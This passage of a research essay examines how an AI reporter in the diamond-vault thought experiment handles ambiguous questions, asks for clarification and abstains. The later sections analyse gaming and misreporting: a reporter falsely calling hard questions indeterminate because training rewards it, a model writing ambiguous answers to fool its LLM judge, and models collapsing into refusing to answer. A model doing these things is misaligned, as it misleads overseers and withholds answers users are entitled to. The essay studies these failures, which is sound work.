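Researchers have worked on answering each interpretation of an ambiguous question since at least 2020, when Min and colleagues released the AmbigQA dataset. Human annotators searched Natural Questions, an existing collection of questions on many subjects, for those with several plausible interpretations. They rewrote each one into more specific questions and supplied the answers. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) gives the example that "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" can become "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?"

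*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) reports that Min and colleagues found over half of the questions they studied were underspecified. In the paper's own random sample of 1,000 items from AmbigQA, 575 were ambiguous, with an average of about 4.3 specific questions each.

In a later dataset, ASQA, the task is to write one long answer that covers all the interpretations. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, object that such answers are wordy and do not state the interpretations explicitly. They trained a model to output a list of interpretations, each paired with its answer. For example, in a request to show horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, the budget could apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, so the model should write two database queries and label each with its interpretation. Saparina and Lapata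 allow at most five pairs, and suggest that clarifying questions may work better if there are more interpretations.

They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. For an ambiguous question, the reward was the share of accepted answers that the model found, so extra answers did not lower it. For a clear question, the reward was divided by the number of answers, so a right answer listed with a wrong one received half the reward. Training required no written interpretations, only questions with several accepted answers, which are often available because annotators disagree.

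The table shows the percentage of ambiguous questions for which each model found every accepted answer. The model with 4 billion parameters is Qwen3 4B, and the much larger one is Qwen3 235B. The last column is for databases from a collection that the researchers did not use in training.

| Model | Conversation | Database queries | New databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, instructions only | 45.5 | 3.8 | 9.3 |
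| 235B, instructions only | 45.5 | 18.3 | 38.2 |
| 4B, after training | 61.0 | 74.1 | 49.1 |

Training let a small model beat one that was almost sixty times larger. But the trained model still missed at least one answer for about 40% of the ambiguous questions in conversation, even though these had only 2.2 accepted answers on average.

It also listed too many interpretations. On clear questions in conversation, only 40.7% of its answers were right. Saparina and Lapata think that when safety matters, listing too many plausible interpretations is better than silently committing to a wrong one. That may be true for a request, where the user can skip the interpretations she did not mean. But in the vault, a spurious interpretation with a different answer would make a clear question look indeterminate.

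Human judges found that the interpretation fitted its answer in at least 90% of the pairs they checked. They did not judge whether each interpretation was a reasonable reading of the question, which is what admissibility requires. Some interpretations only paraphrased the question. Others were as generic as "The question is ambiguous", sometimes with the answer "Unknown", which again confuses indeterminacy with ignorance.

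These systems cover only part of what the vault needs. Their questions mostly leave out a detail or have an unclear grammatical structure, and few involve a borderline case. The format also pairs each interpretation with an answer instead of a probability, so it could show the disagreement in case 4 but not the 0.5 in case 3 or the 0.4 in case 5.

### Ambiguity collapse

Most language models do not list interpretations unless someone trains or instructs them to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who use "ambiguity" broadly to include vagueness, call the usual result "ambiguity collapse". It happens when a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the process by which people would normally argue about its meaning.

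One example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues is an American insurance dispute about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". The judge, Kevin Newsom, used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of the word. The model answered that it can count as landscaping, but gave the opposite answer to other prompts. Critics usually complain that such answers are unreliable, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think even a perfectly reliable model would be a problem here, because the judge's question assumes a single correct answer. Normally a judge would compare the competing definitions and give public reasons for choosing one, which others could challenge on appeal.

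The listener can lose the alternative meanings, as in the trampoline case, and can also lose any sign that a case was borderline. In 2023 a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to find library books that depict "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case, but a "yes" or "no" from the model groups it with books that nobody would argue about. In case 4, a reporter that outputs a plain "no" likewise gives no sign that the diamond is a borderline case.

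People and institutions also settle ambiguous terms all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ because a single model does it for huge numbers of users, people tend to treat its output as final, and there is usually no procedure for contesting it. They also accept that a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful. Their paper identifies a pattern and its risks but does not measure how common it is.

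Su and Cardie measured something close to it by testing ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on AmbigQA. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When the same models simply had to answer, typically more than 95% of their responses contained a direct answer, and very few mentioned any ambiguity. So models can often detect an ambiguity that they don't mention in their answers. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate but made the models even less likely to mention the ambiguity.

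Newer models do much the same. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,142 ambiguous AmbigQA questions into 3,649 test conversations, one for each meaning a user might have in mind. A simulated user corrected the model whenever it assumed the wrong meaning. Without special instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 usually answered immediately. Only 30.5% of Claude's conversations and 31.8% of GPT-5.4's had no wrong assumption or needless question. This is about what one would expect from a model that always picks the same meaning for a given question and keeps it until the user objects, since that model would match the user in 1,142 of the 3,649 conversations, or 31.3%.

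Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest interfaces that show several interpretations side by side, with brief reasons and a note of where they differ. Some of their own arguments are reasons to be cautious about such lists. They cite evidence that models describe concepts such as "democracy" in a few generic ways and leave out rarer but reasonable ones, so a list can look complete when it isn't. They also point out that agreements sometimes depend on leaving a word open. The owner and her insurer may have signed their policy only because neither asked what "original" meant.

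### Who writes the list

The owner has the best claim to write the list, because it is her question and she will act on the answer. But she would have to think of the relevant distinctions before she knew what had happened. Few people who buy a diamond wonder whether they care about its atoms or its continuity, because the two normally go together.

The reporter has access to what the predictor has worked out, so it can tell which distinctions matter in a given case. But language models are not good at finding alternative meanings. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) describes tests on 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences, in which models often missed the alternative meanings and gave some far-fetched ones when explicitly asked. A reporter that missed meanings would hide disagreement between the possible answers, and far-fetched meanings would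 add disagreement that isn't real.

Rephrasing the question several times does not solve this. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, point out that a model has to understand a question to rephrase it, so it may already have chosen one meaning. All the new versions would then share that meaning. Sampling several answers to the original question has a different weakness. The answers may differ because the question has several meanings or because the model is unreliable.

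Chen and colleagues instead made small mechanical changes to each question, such as swapping a word for a synonym or "who's" for "who is", and measured how much the answers varied. They scored each method by how often it would rank a random ambiguous question above a random clear one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. Their best method averaged about 0.63 to 0.64 for each of three families of fairly small models, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for the best existing methods. It would still miss many ambiguous questions, and it detects that a question may have several meanings but doesn't identify them.

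A third party could also write the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation method that they credit to Dave Wilner. A model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts conflict, the case goes back to the policy's writers as a sign that the wording needs work. This resembles the procedure for the vault, except that precisifications are supposed to differ in meaning, while paraphrases may not.

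The reporter could propose entries, because it has the facts, and the owner could strike out any meaning she would never accept and add her own. Someone else could test every entry on the agreed clear cases, because they can spot a mistake there without knowing what happened in the vault. If the answer decides whether an insurer has to pay, neither the owner nor the insurer should decide the final list alone. They could agree on the entries when they sign the policy, and add a rule for meanings that neither of them thought of.

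## Asking which meaning was intended

The reporter could ask the owner which meaning of "original" she intended, instead of listing an answer for each. In case 4, the slow replacement, it might ask, "Do you mean the same atoms, or the same object even if its atoms have changed?" Once she replies, it can give a plain "yes" or "no".

The owner learns less from the request alone than she would from a list. She learns that the answer depends on the meaning, but not what the answer is under either meaning. But if she knows that the reporter asks only when the answers differ, she can rule out cases 1 and 2 and infer that the diamond is neither plainly untouched nor plainly swapped.

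### When a question is worth asking

Asking pays when three conditions hold:

- the likely meanings lead to different answers;
- the difference would change what the owner does;
- the expected gain is larger than the cost of the delay.

The gain is the average result when the reporter knows her meaning, minus the average result of its best guess.

Suppose the owner must decide today whether to pay $2,000 to guard the vault for another year. Keeping the original diamond is worth $10,000 to her, any other stone is worth nothing, and thieves will certainly empty an unguarded vault. She has one meaning in mind, and the reporter gives a 70% probability to "same continuous object" and 30% to "same matter". In case 4, the answer is "yes" under the first meaning and "no" under the second.

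If the reporter guesses "yes", she pays for the guard, and her expected gain is 0.7 × $10,000 − $2,000 = $5,000. If it guesses "no", she doesn't pay and gains nothing. If it asks first, she pays only when the stone is the one she cares about, and her expected gain is 0.7 × $8,000 = $5,600. Asking is therefore worth $600, and the reporter should ask if the delay costs less than that.

The gain changes with the reporter's confidence about her meaning.

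| Probability that she means "same continuous object" | Result of the best guess | Result of asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $7,500 | $7,600 | $100 |
| 0.7 | $5,000 | $5,600 | $600 |
| 0.5 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.2 | $0 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 0.05 | $0 | $400 | $400 |

The gain peaks at 0.2 rather than 0.5 because wrongly giving up the diamond is four times as bad as wrongly guarding it. A reporter that asked whenever it was unsure of the meaning, without considering how bad each mistake would be, would ask at the wrong times.

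In case 3, there is an even chance that a thief took the diamond, so the probability of "yes" is 0.5 on both meanings. Paying for the guard gives 0.5 × $10,000 − $2,000 = $3,000 whichever meaning she intended, so her reply is worth nothing. A clearer question would not help the reporter determine whether the theft happened, but a test could. With the test result, she would pay for the guard only if the diamond was there and could expect $4,000, so the test is worth up to $1,000. In case 4 the test is worth nothing, because the predictor already has that information.

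In Case 5, there is a 60% chance of a slow replacement and a 40% chance that nobody touched the diamond. The probability of "yes" is 1.0 on one meaning and 0.4 on the other, but she should pay for the guard on both, since even a 0.4 chance of keeping the original is worth $4,000. Asking which meaning she intended is therefore useful only if her reply would affect some other decision. Suppose a $500 test would show whether anyone replaced the atoms. If she means "same matter", the test raises her expected gain from $2,000 to $2,700. If she means "same continuous object", she shouldn't buy it. With a 0.3 chance that she means "same matter", asking is worth 0.3 × $700 = $210.

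When a question has only two meanings, listing the answer for each is usually better than asking which was intended. The owner can read the answer for the meaning she had in mind and get the full $600 gain without waiting. Saparina and Lapata cite the saved round of conversation as an advantage of their lists. Asking is better when there are too many meanings to list, or when the reporter's answer triggers an action before the owner reads it.

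Asking the owner which meaning she intended can also be better than giving her both answers when she stands to profit from one of them. If she reads that the insurer must pay on one meaning and not on the other, she may decide that she always meant the profitable one. Asking her first reduces this temptation but doesn't remove it, because she can guess from the question that something has happened to the stone. It would be safer to ask when she signs the policy.

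### Finding out a meaning and choosing one

The example assumed that the owner had one meaning in mind. If so, her question is ambiguous only to the reporter, and she can clear up the ambiguity by saying what she meant. Her reply is a claim about her own intention, and it could be false if she misremembers or lies.

Perhaps more often, she never thought about atoms. The question is then vague for her too, and a reporter that asks "Which did you mean?" presupposes an answer that doesn't exist. She may pick the first option on the screen or invent an intention she never had. The reporter should instead tell her that it is asking her to decide. For example: "Your question doesn't settle whether a stone rebuilt atom by atom counts as the original. The diamond is there if it does and gone if it doesn't. No further evidence will decide this, so the choice is yours."

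An owner who is choosing a meaning needs to know the consequences, but one who is reporting what she meant doesn't need them and may be swayed by them. The reporter won't always know which the owner is doing. The simplest remedy is to include "I hadn't thought about it" among the possible replies and explain the consequences only to an owner who picks it.

The meaning of the probabilities in the worked example also depends on whether she had a meaning in mind. If she had "same continuous object" in mind, 0.7 is the probability of something that is already true or false. If she had nothing in mind, 0.7 can only be a forecast of what she will choose, and no choice is the correct one. She also can't make $8,000 by announcing that the rebuilt stone counts, because a definition won't make her care about a stone that she doesn't care about.

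The reporter might therefore do better to ask about her purpose. If she says she plans to sell the diamond, the reporter can tell her whether a jeweller would accept it as the stone on the certificate, a question that may have a clear answer even in case 4. If she says it was her grandmother's, she still has to make up her mind.

The reporter should record whether she was explaining what she had meant by the word or deciding on a meaning now. An explanation applies to the question she asked and to any earlier question in which she used the word the same way. A decision applies only from today, so it doesn't change what she and her insurer agreed to last year, when neither of them had made it.

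Her reply may also leave the question unsettled. If she answers "the same matter" and 40% of the stone's original atoms remain, the reporter still doesn't know whether that is enough, but it can ask her. Asking for an exact limit would be tedious and unnecessary, and any figure would be arbitrary.

### Predicting the reply

A capable reporter should seldom need to ask which meaning was intended. Christiano and colleagues treat the ability to predict how people would clarify a question's terms as one sign that a model understands the question. A reporter with this ability could work out what the owner would say about a stone rebuilt atom by atom, then answer her original question directly. In the guard example, a reporter that is 99% sure of her meaning gains only $20 by asking.

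The reporter should predict what the owner would say if she knew that someone had replaced the diamond's atoms. A human simulator would instead predict what she would say after watching the video, which is that her diamond is obviously still there. So a reporter can use a model of the owner to interpret her words, but not to find out what happened in the vault.

Knowing how people in general use a word may not be enough either. *Let Me Clarify* (2026), which is about language models that learn a user's subjective preferences, points out that a request can be ambiguous from one person and clear from another. A reporter that has never dealt with this owner may know that most people mean the continuous object but not whether she does.

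Prediction could also help separate ambiguity from vagueness. The reporter could predict the questioner's replies to several clarifying questions that present the same choice in different words and order. If the predicted reply stays the same, she probably has a settled meaning, which the reporter can use, but if it changes with the wording, she probably has none. Nobody seems to have tested this on borderline cases, and a reporter could mistake its own poor predictions for her indecision.

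When the owner has no settled meaning, even a very reliable forecast of her choice is a poor substitute for letting her choose. A family solicitor who is nearly certain which of two houses a client will keep would still ask before selling the other. If the reporter acts on its forecast, the owner also never finds out that there was something to decide.

### When there is no one to ask

The SmartVault may compare thousands of plans before it carries one out. Suppose it considers 10,000, and 300 of them would leave the stone a borderline case. If it asks the owner about each of the 300 and each question takes her a minute, she will spend five hours answering questions about plans that the system will mostly discard.

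The system can avoid nearly all of these questions by rejecting every plan with an unclear outcome, as long as enough clearly safe plans remain. If a borderline plan looks much better, the system can ask the owner about that plan alone. Say the best clearly safe plan costs $5,000 and the best borderline plan costs $4,700. If there is a 70% chance that the owner would accept the borderline outcome, asking is worth at most 0.7 × $300 = $210. That takes one question instead of 300, and if she rejects the plan, the system can use the safe one.

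The system could also ask her once, in advance. If all 300 plans depend on whether a rebuilt stone counts, one ruling would cover them. But the system may then apply the ruling to cases she never pictured. For example, she may have agreed that a stone rebuilt over many years is still hers, and the search may find a plan that rebuilds it in an afternoon. The system should store the case she ruled on along with the ruling, and ask again when a new case differs in a way that could matter to her.

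Any fixed set of questions seems unlikely to last forever. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which examines when AI agents should ask for clarification during long tasks, cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents risk catastrophe unless the number of questions they ask keeps growing in proportion to the time they spend working. The people who run the vault should plan for a small, steady stream of requests.

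Sometimes the person who should answer doesn't exist yet. In the chain of delegates that Christiano and colleagues sketch, only the first person can reply. The AI has to predict what the others would say, and a mistaken prediction about a borderline case would pass down the chain unnoticed.

### How well language models ask

Language models have mostly asked too few clarifying questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support users' control over their own decisions, and one part scores them on asking such questions. The average score on that part was 24.2%. Twelve of the older models scored under 10%, meaning they virtually never asked. The newest models at the time, GPT-5 with and without extended thinking, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%.

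An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.9%, but its score fell with almost any addition to the query, such as a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant. A behaviour so easily disrupted would be a weak basis for a security system. The researchers did not establish why this happened, and did not see the same sensitivity in other models or the other behaviours they tested.

The models that Su and Cardie tested often recognised that a question was ambiguous but still answered without asking which meaning was intended. Retrieved passages made them even less likely to ask. This is worrying for the vault, where the reporter has far more information than any search engine could supply, and more information about the atoms does not settle what "original" means.

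*AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews similar results for longer conversations and for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one benchmark, ten models all asked too few questions, and the problem got worse as the conversation went on. In another, agents that lacked a detail a tool required tended to make it up instead of asking.

People don't always ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared humans and language models in a task where a builder follows spoken-style instructions. The human builders rarely asked about an ambiguous phrase directly. One heard "the same thing", went ahead, and only later discovered that it meant mirroring a lot of work. A language model given an unclear reference to "the previous one" offered the two possible interpretations and asked which was right. Going ahead is sensible when mistakes show up quickly and are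 easy to undo. In the vault, the owner may never notice a wrong guess, because they see only a "yes".

Telling a model to ask doesn't fix the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models told to ask either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Needless questions are also a failure, but a test made up only of unclear requests would give full marks to a model that always asks. *AgentAbstain* therefore pairs situations where an agent should ask with variants where it should act. HiL-Bench, described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, penalises both needless questions and failures to refer a matter to a person.

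Li and colleagues trained a model separately on when to ask and how. For "when", the model received a reward or a penalty at the end, depending on whether the question was labelled as ambiguous. For "how", they measured what each reply from the user contributed:

information gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

A second, unchanging model estimates the probability of the correct answer before and after the reply. If the reply raises it from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. If the question was so vague that the reply doesn't change the probability, the gain is 0. Their 7-billion-parameter model beat the strongest competing method, which used a larger model, on three benchmarks with questions about tables, text passages and general knowledge.

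This measure separates case 3 from an ambiguous case 4. In case 3, no reply from the owner changes the probability of the correct answer, so a question scores zero. In case 4, if she had a meaning in mind, her reply identifies the correct answer and the question scores high. But if she had none, there was no correct answer before she replied, and the measure has nothing to compare. The method in *Let Me Clarify* seems to have the same limitation. It simulates conversations with artificial users and scores each candidate question by the accuracy of the final answer. Both methods teach a model to find out what someone meant, but not to tell her that she has a decision to make.

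*When and What to Ask* (2026) presents AskBench, a benchmark that turns ordinary question sets into conversations with a checklist of points the model should raise. Some of the tests involve users who confidently state something false. If the vault's owner asks whether the thief came before midnight when there was no thief, the reporter needs to correct the owner instead of offering a choice between meanings. Training against the checklists improved both the models' questions and their final answers. However, according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, research on agents shows that the chance to ask recovers only part of the performance they lose when a task is underspecified.

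### Asking and assuming in OpenAI's guidelines

Developers have to decide which of these errors to prefer. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, says the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, a rule close to the third condition above. By default, the model should attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

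The October 2025 version of the document gives examples. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, say so, and invite a correction. Asking whether the user means New York or Minnesota counts as a violation. If the user asks for "the roster of the giants", the model should ask which of three teams she means or cover them all, unless it remembers that she supports one of them. If a developer requests a code translation and wants only code back, the model should pick a likely environment and record the choice in a comment rather than ask where the code will run.

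The comment is a good model for automatic screening, where the reporter could store its assumption beside each answer. The Rochester rule carries over less well. A user who meant Minnesota will notice the mistake as soon as she reads "New York", but the owner who reads "yes" in case 4 has no reason to suspect an assumption. The reporter would have to make the assumption explicit, as in "Yes, if a stone rebuilt atom by atom counts as the original."

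OpenAI's guidance is more cautious for agents. When a user's goals are unclear, the model should minimise the expected harm from irreversible mistakes, and it should agree with the user in advance on when it must pause for clarification or approval. The document also warns that constant requests to confirm trivial steps could train people to approve everything automatically. The calculation for the guard left out this risk and included only the delay. An owner who has approved fifty needless requests may approve the one about her diamond without reading it. A reporter could also use needless questions to put off answering.

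The guidelines don't distinguish a user whose intention is unclear from one who hasn't formed an intention. They list "user intent" as a cause of uncertainty, which suggests that there is an intention to discover. They also group private information with historical counterfactuals, questions about what would have happened if events had gone differently, as matters on which the nature of the world rules out a definitive answer. But somebody usually knows the private information, so the user may be able to get it by asking, whereas nobody can answer a counterfactual question if nothing settles what would have happened.

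## Why a reporter may call hard questions indeterminate

Each of the four designs lets the reporter respond without committing to "yes" or "no". The owner needs this in case 4, where someone has slowly replaced the diamond's atoms. In case 2, where a thief has quickly swapped the stone for a perfect fake, the question has an answer, so "indeterminate" is false. A reporter can learn to make false claims of indeterminacy without any intent to deceive, because ordinary training may reward them.

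### The threshold

Suppose that judges score every response during training. A right answer earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1. A claim of indeterminacy that nobody refutes earns *a*, a number between −1 and 1 that the designers choose. If the reporter's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving that answer earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

The claim earns *a* for certain, so it pays better than answering whenever

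p < (1 + a) / 2

The threshold is 0.5 if *a* is 0 and 0.65 if *a* is 0.3. If *a* is −1, a claim of indeterminacy scores no better than a wrong answer, so the reporter never gains by making one. If *a* is 1, the reporter gains by making one whenever it is less than certain.

The inequality has no term for whether the question has an answer. In case 4, neither "yes" nor "no" is right, so *p* is 0 and the reporter correctly calls the question indeterminate. On a hard but clear question with *p* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.3, it makes the same claim falsely. The scores depend only on the risk of error, which can be high because the question is hard or because it has no right answer.

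*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how language models respond to scoring rules, credits the general form of this rule to a 1970 result by Chow. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, derived the expression 2p − 1 for models that may respond "I don't know". The incentive is reasonable for that response, since a model with a 40% chance of being right does not know the answer and should say so. But giving the same score to "no fact" rewards a false claim when the question does have an answer.

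A yes-or-no question gives some protection. If the reporter's probabilities are accurate, its likelier answer is right at least half the time, so when *a* = 0, calling the question indeterminate is never better than answering. The protection disappears if *a* is above 0 or if the question has many possible answers, such as "Where is the diamond now?"

It also weakens if the judges are unreliable, because *p* is really the probability that they will mark the answer right. Suppose the reporter is certain that a thief swapped the stone, but half the judges trust the video and would mark "no" as wrong. Then "yes" and "no" both score 0 on average, and "indeterminate" scores 0.3. With *a* = 0.3, "indeterminate" scores highest whenever between 35% and 65% of judges would accept the true answer. If fewer would, the reporter does better by copying their mistake, as a human simulator does. So the reporter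 has the strongest incentive to call a question indeterminate when people disagree about what happened, no matter how much the predictor has worked out.

The reporter doesn't have to calculate any of this. Reinforcement learning makes a response more common if it gets more reward than the alternatives, so the reporter can develop a habit of calling risky questions indeterminate. It may also apply this habit to the wrong questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, notes that the rule makes answering worthwhile only when *p* is high enough but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate *p* accurately.

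### A claim that nobody can mark down

The designers may have arrived at *a* without choosing it, through how they handle human uncertainty. In an appendix on errors in training data, Christiano and colleagues suggest a forgiving way to score answers. The training process generates an alternative to the reporter's answer, and a person compares the two. The reporter's answer gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise.

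There is a good reason for this leniency. If training penalised every departure from what people would have said, it would favour a human simulator that copies their arbitrary choices over a direct translator. But the leniency also means that the answer "indeterminate" is seldom penalised, because a person who can't follow a case can seldom say that this answer is unambiguously worse than another.

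Suppose the reporter gives a 60% probability to a quick swap and 40% to an untouched diamond. After the reporter answers, a laboratory tells the judge only whether the stone's atoms are the ones the owner bought.

- If the atoms are new, a thief may have swapped the stone or slowly replaced it. "Yes" is worse than "indeterminate" in both histories, but the judge can't tell whether "indeterminate" is worse than "no".
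- If the atoms are the old ones, nobody may have touched the stone, or a thief may have taken it apart and rebuilt it. Now "no" is the clearly worse answer, and the judge can't tell whether "indeterminate" is worse than "yes".

The reporter therefore has an expected loss of 0.4 if it outputs "no", 0.6 if it outputs "yes" and 0 if it outputs "indeterminate". An unrefuted claim of indeterminacy gets the same perfect score as a correct answer, which corresponds to *a* = 1 and a threshold of 1.

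Christiano and colleagues did not design the rule for a reporter that can answer "indeterminate", and in their procedure people ask only questions that they think have an unambiguous answer. On those questions a judge would mark "indeterminate" as worse. But if designers later add harder questions, or start training a no-fact label, the judge will penalise a claim of indeterminacy only where she understands what happened. A reporter could easily learn from this to make the claim only in cases that people can't follow.

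The appendix also proposes training an AI critic to point out how a human judgement might be wrong. It accepts that people will then often make no judgement, provided that enough cases remain in which they are confident. A critic would help with the judge who trusts a doctored video. But it would also make it safer for the reporter to claim falsely that a question is indeterminate, because the judge would have to rule out each strange history the critic mentions before she could mark the claim down.

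### Copying people's puzzlement

A reporter could also learn to make false claims from human rulings, even if the scoring gives it no reason to avoid risk. To train a no-fact label, designers need people to rule on which questions lack an answer. At least two rules could fit those rulings:

- Output "indeterminate" if the concept gives out on the facts that the predictor has worked out.
- Output "indeterminate" if a person who saw the evidence would be puzzled about the answer.

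A direct translator follows the first rule and a human simulator follows the second. They agree wherever people understand what happened, because people are puzzled by a half-rebuilt stone but not by an ordinary theft.

They disagree on some hard clear questions. When the video looks normal, as in case 2, the simulator outputs "yes". But suppose the pedestal sinks into the floor and comes back up a second later with a stone on it, while the vault carries out thousands of motor commands that nobody can interpret. There is a definite answer to whether someone swapped the stone under the floor, but people would be baffled, so the simulator may output "indeterminate" even though the predictor has tracked the diamond down and back.

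Mistaken rulings make the puzzlement rule more likely to win, since only a simulator can reproduce them. Christiano and colleagues write that if training an honest reporter takes a billion examples, the error rate may have to be about one in a billion, whereas a method that needs only 10,000 examples could clearly tolerate any rate significantly below one in 10,000. They think people could reach very low error rates on questions they can answer with confidence. Such rates seem much less likely for rulings on indeterminacy, where competent speakers disagree.

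A reporter that copies people's puzzlement keeps making false claims even if its *p* is 1, because its output depends on what confuses them. But false claims that come from the threshold become rarer as the reporter becomes more accurate and the judges more reliable, because *p* rises.

### Training models to respond "I don't know"

The training experiments closest to this problem rewarded models for saying "I don't know", not for claiming that a question is indeterminate, so they can't show whether a model would lie about why it hasn't answered. They do show how strongly a reward can draw a model away from answering.

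Most of the experiments used a method called GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same question, and each response gets a score. Training then subtracts the group's average from each score, divides the result by the spread of the scores, and makes the responses that scored above average more likely.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to two openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. When a right answer earned +1 and anything else earned −1, the models almost stopped responding "I don't know", as expected with a threshold of 0. With documents, training raised Llama's share of right answers from 48.8% to 60.3% and lowered its share of wrong answers from 43.5% to 39.5%. That left 0.2% for all other responses, including "I don't know".

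When "I don't know" earned 0, Llama was right on 56.6% of questions, wrong on 19.4% and abstained on 24.0%. On a harder subset, where hardly any method produced a right answer, it abstained on 84.5% of the questions and was wrong on the rest. That is good behaviour for a model admitting ignorance, but if the response had meant "this question has no answer", and the questions did have answers, the model would have made a false claim about most of the hard ones.

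#### How the payment changes abstention

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider set of reward values on smaller models. They used MedMCQA, a collection of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Wei and colleagues also tried three reward values for their Llama model. The table combines the two experiments and shows the percentage of questions on which each model abstained after training.

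| Payment for "I don't know" | Threshold | Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | Granite-3.3-2B, MedMCQA | Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 15.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | not tested | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 24.0 | 78.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | not tested | 100 | 41.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 33.7 | not tested | not tested |

The MedMCQA columns fit the threshold fairly well. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a reward of −0.5 for abstaining gives a model no reason to abstain, and neither model did. Before training, and without the fifth option, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. Granite's accuracy is below the threshold of 0.5 for a reward of 0, and it abstained on most questions once the reward reached that level. Qwen's accuracy is just above the threshold of 0.65 for a reward of 0.3, and it still answered more than half the questions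 at that reward.

The models also lost many right answers. At a reward of 0.3, Qwen's share of wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its share of right answers fell from 67.5% to 48.0%. So nearly half of its new "I don't know" responses replaced answers that would have been right. Granite stopped answering, and its share of right answers fell to 0. Every question in this collection has a correct option, so if the fifth option had been "no fact", all of the "I don't know" responses would have been false claims of indeterminacy. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but a change from 0% to 100% is too large to be noise.

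Jha and colleagues also found that a model has to try a response before a reward can reinforce it. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, and reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining left the rate at 0. When the researchers first taught the model to abstain on problems it had got wrong and then ran reinforcement learning, it abstained on 44.4% of the problems at a reward of −0.5 and on 96.1% at a reward of 0, where it solved only 1.9%. The vault's designers face the same problem, because once they teach the reporter to use a no-fact label, further training can make it overuse the label.

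#### Collapse into silence

The scores of +1, 0 and −1 worked less well for Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *KARL*. They trained the same two models as Wei and colleagues on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, without retrieved documents. Llama's abstention rate rose from 6.0% to 53.6%, while its share of right answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9%. Qwen's abstention rate rose from 32.5% to 83.0%, and its share of right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. In the run with the smallest batch size, 64, the model came to abstain on every question and then stopped learning, because all the responses in each group had the same score.

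Gao and colleagues trace the collapse to early training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, an abstention scores above average if its reward is greater than −1. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, a reward of −0.9 pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as a reward of 0.3. The size of the reward matters only in groups that also contain a right answer. So the threshold describes which response earns the highest reward, but a model may collapse into abstaining before it has found the right answers it could have given.

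After training on trivia, Llama also abstained more often on other subjects. Its abstention rate on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 2.1% to 28.1%, and its accuracy there fell from 64.3% to 53.4%.

An appendix to *KARL* describes a model that began to write ambiguous responses during training. Gao and colleagues were using a language model as a judge to sort responses into right, wrong and "I don't know". The judge could read an ambiguous response as right if the correct answer appeared somewhere in it and as an admission of ignorance if not, so the model escaped the penalty for errors. They solved this by searching for fixed phrases such as "I don't know" before the judge saw the response. A reporter that blames an unclear concept to avoid answering a hard question would be exploiting its judges in much the same way.

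#### Payments that depend on difficulty

Pan and colleagues object that scores of +1, 0 and −1 fix the threshold at 0.5 for every question. During training, they estimate *p* from eight responses to each question, as the share of attempted answers that are right, and add 1 − 2*p* to the score for abstaining. That score is then highest when all the model's attempts fail and lowest when they all succeed. But it exceeds the expected score for answering, 2*p* − 1, exactly when *p* is below 0.5, so the adjustment changes the strength of the incentive on either side of the threshold without moving the threshold itself.

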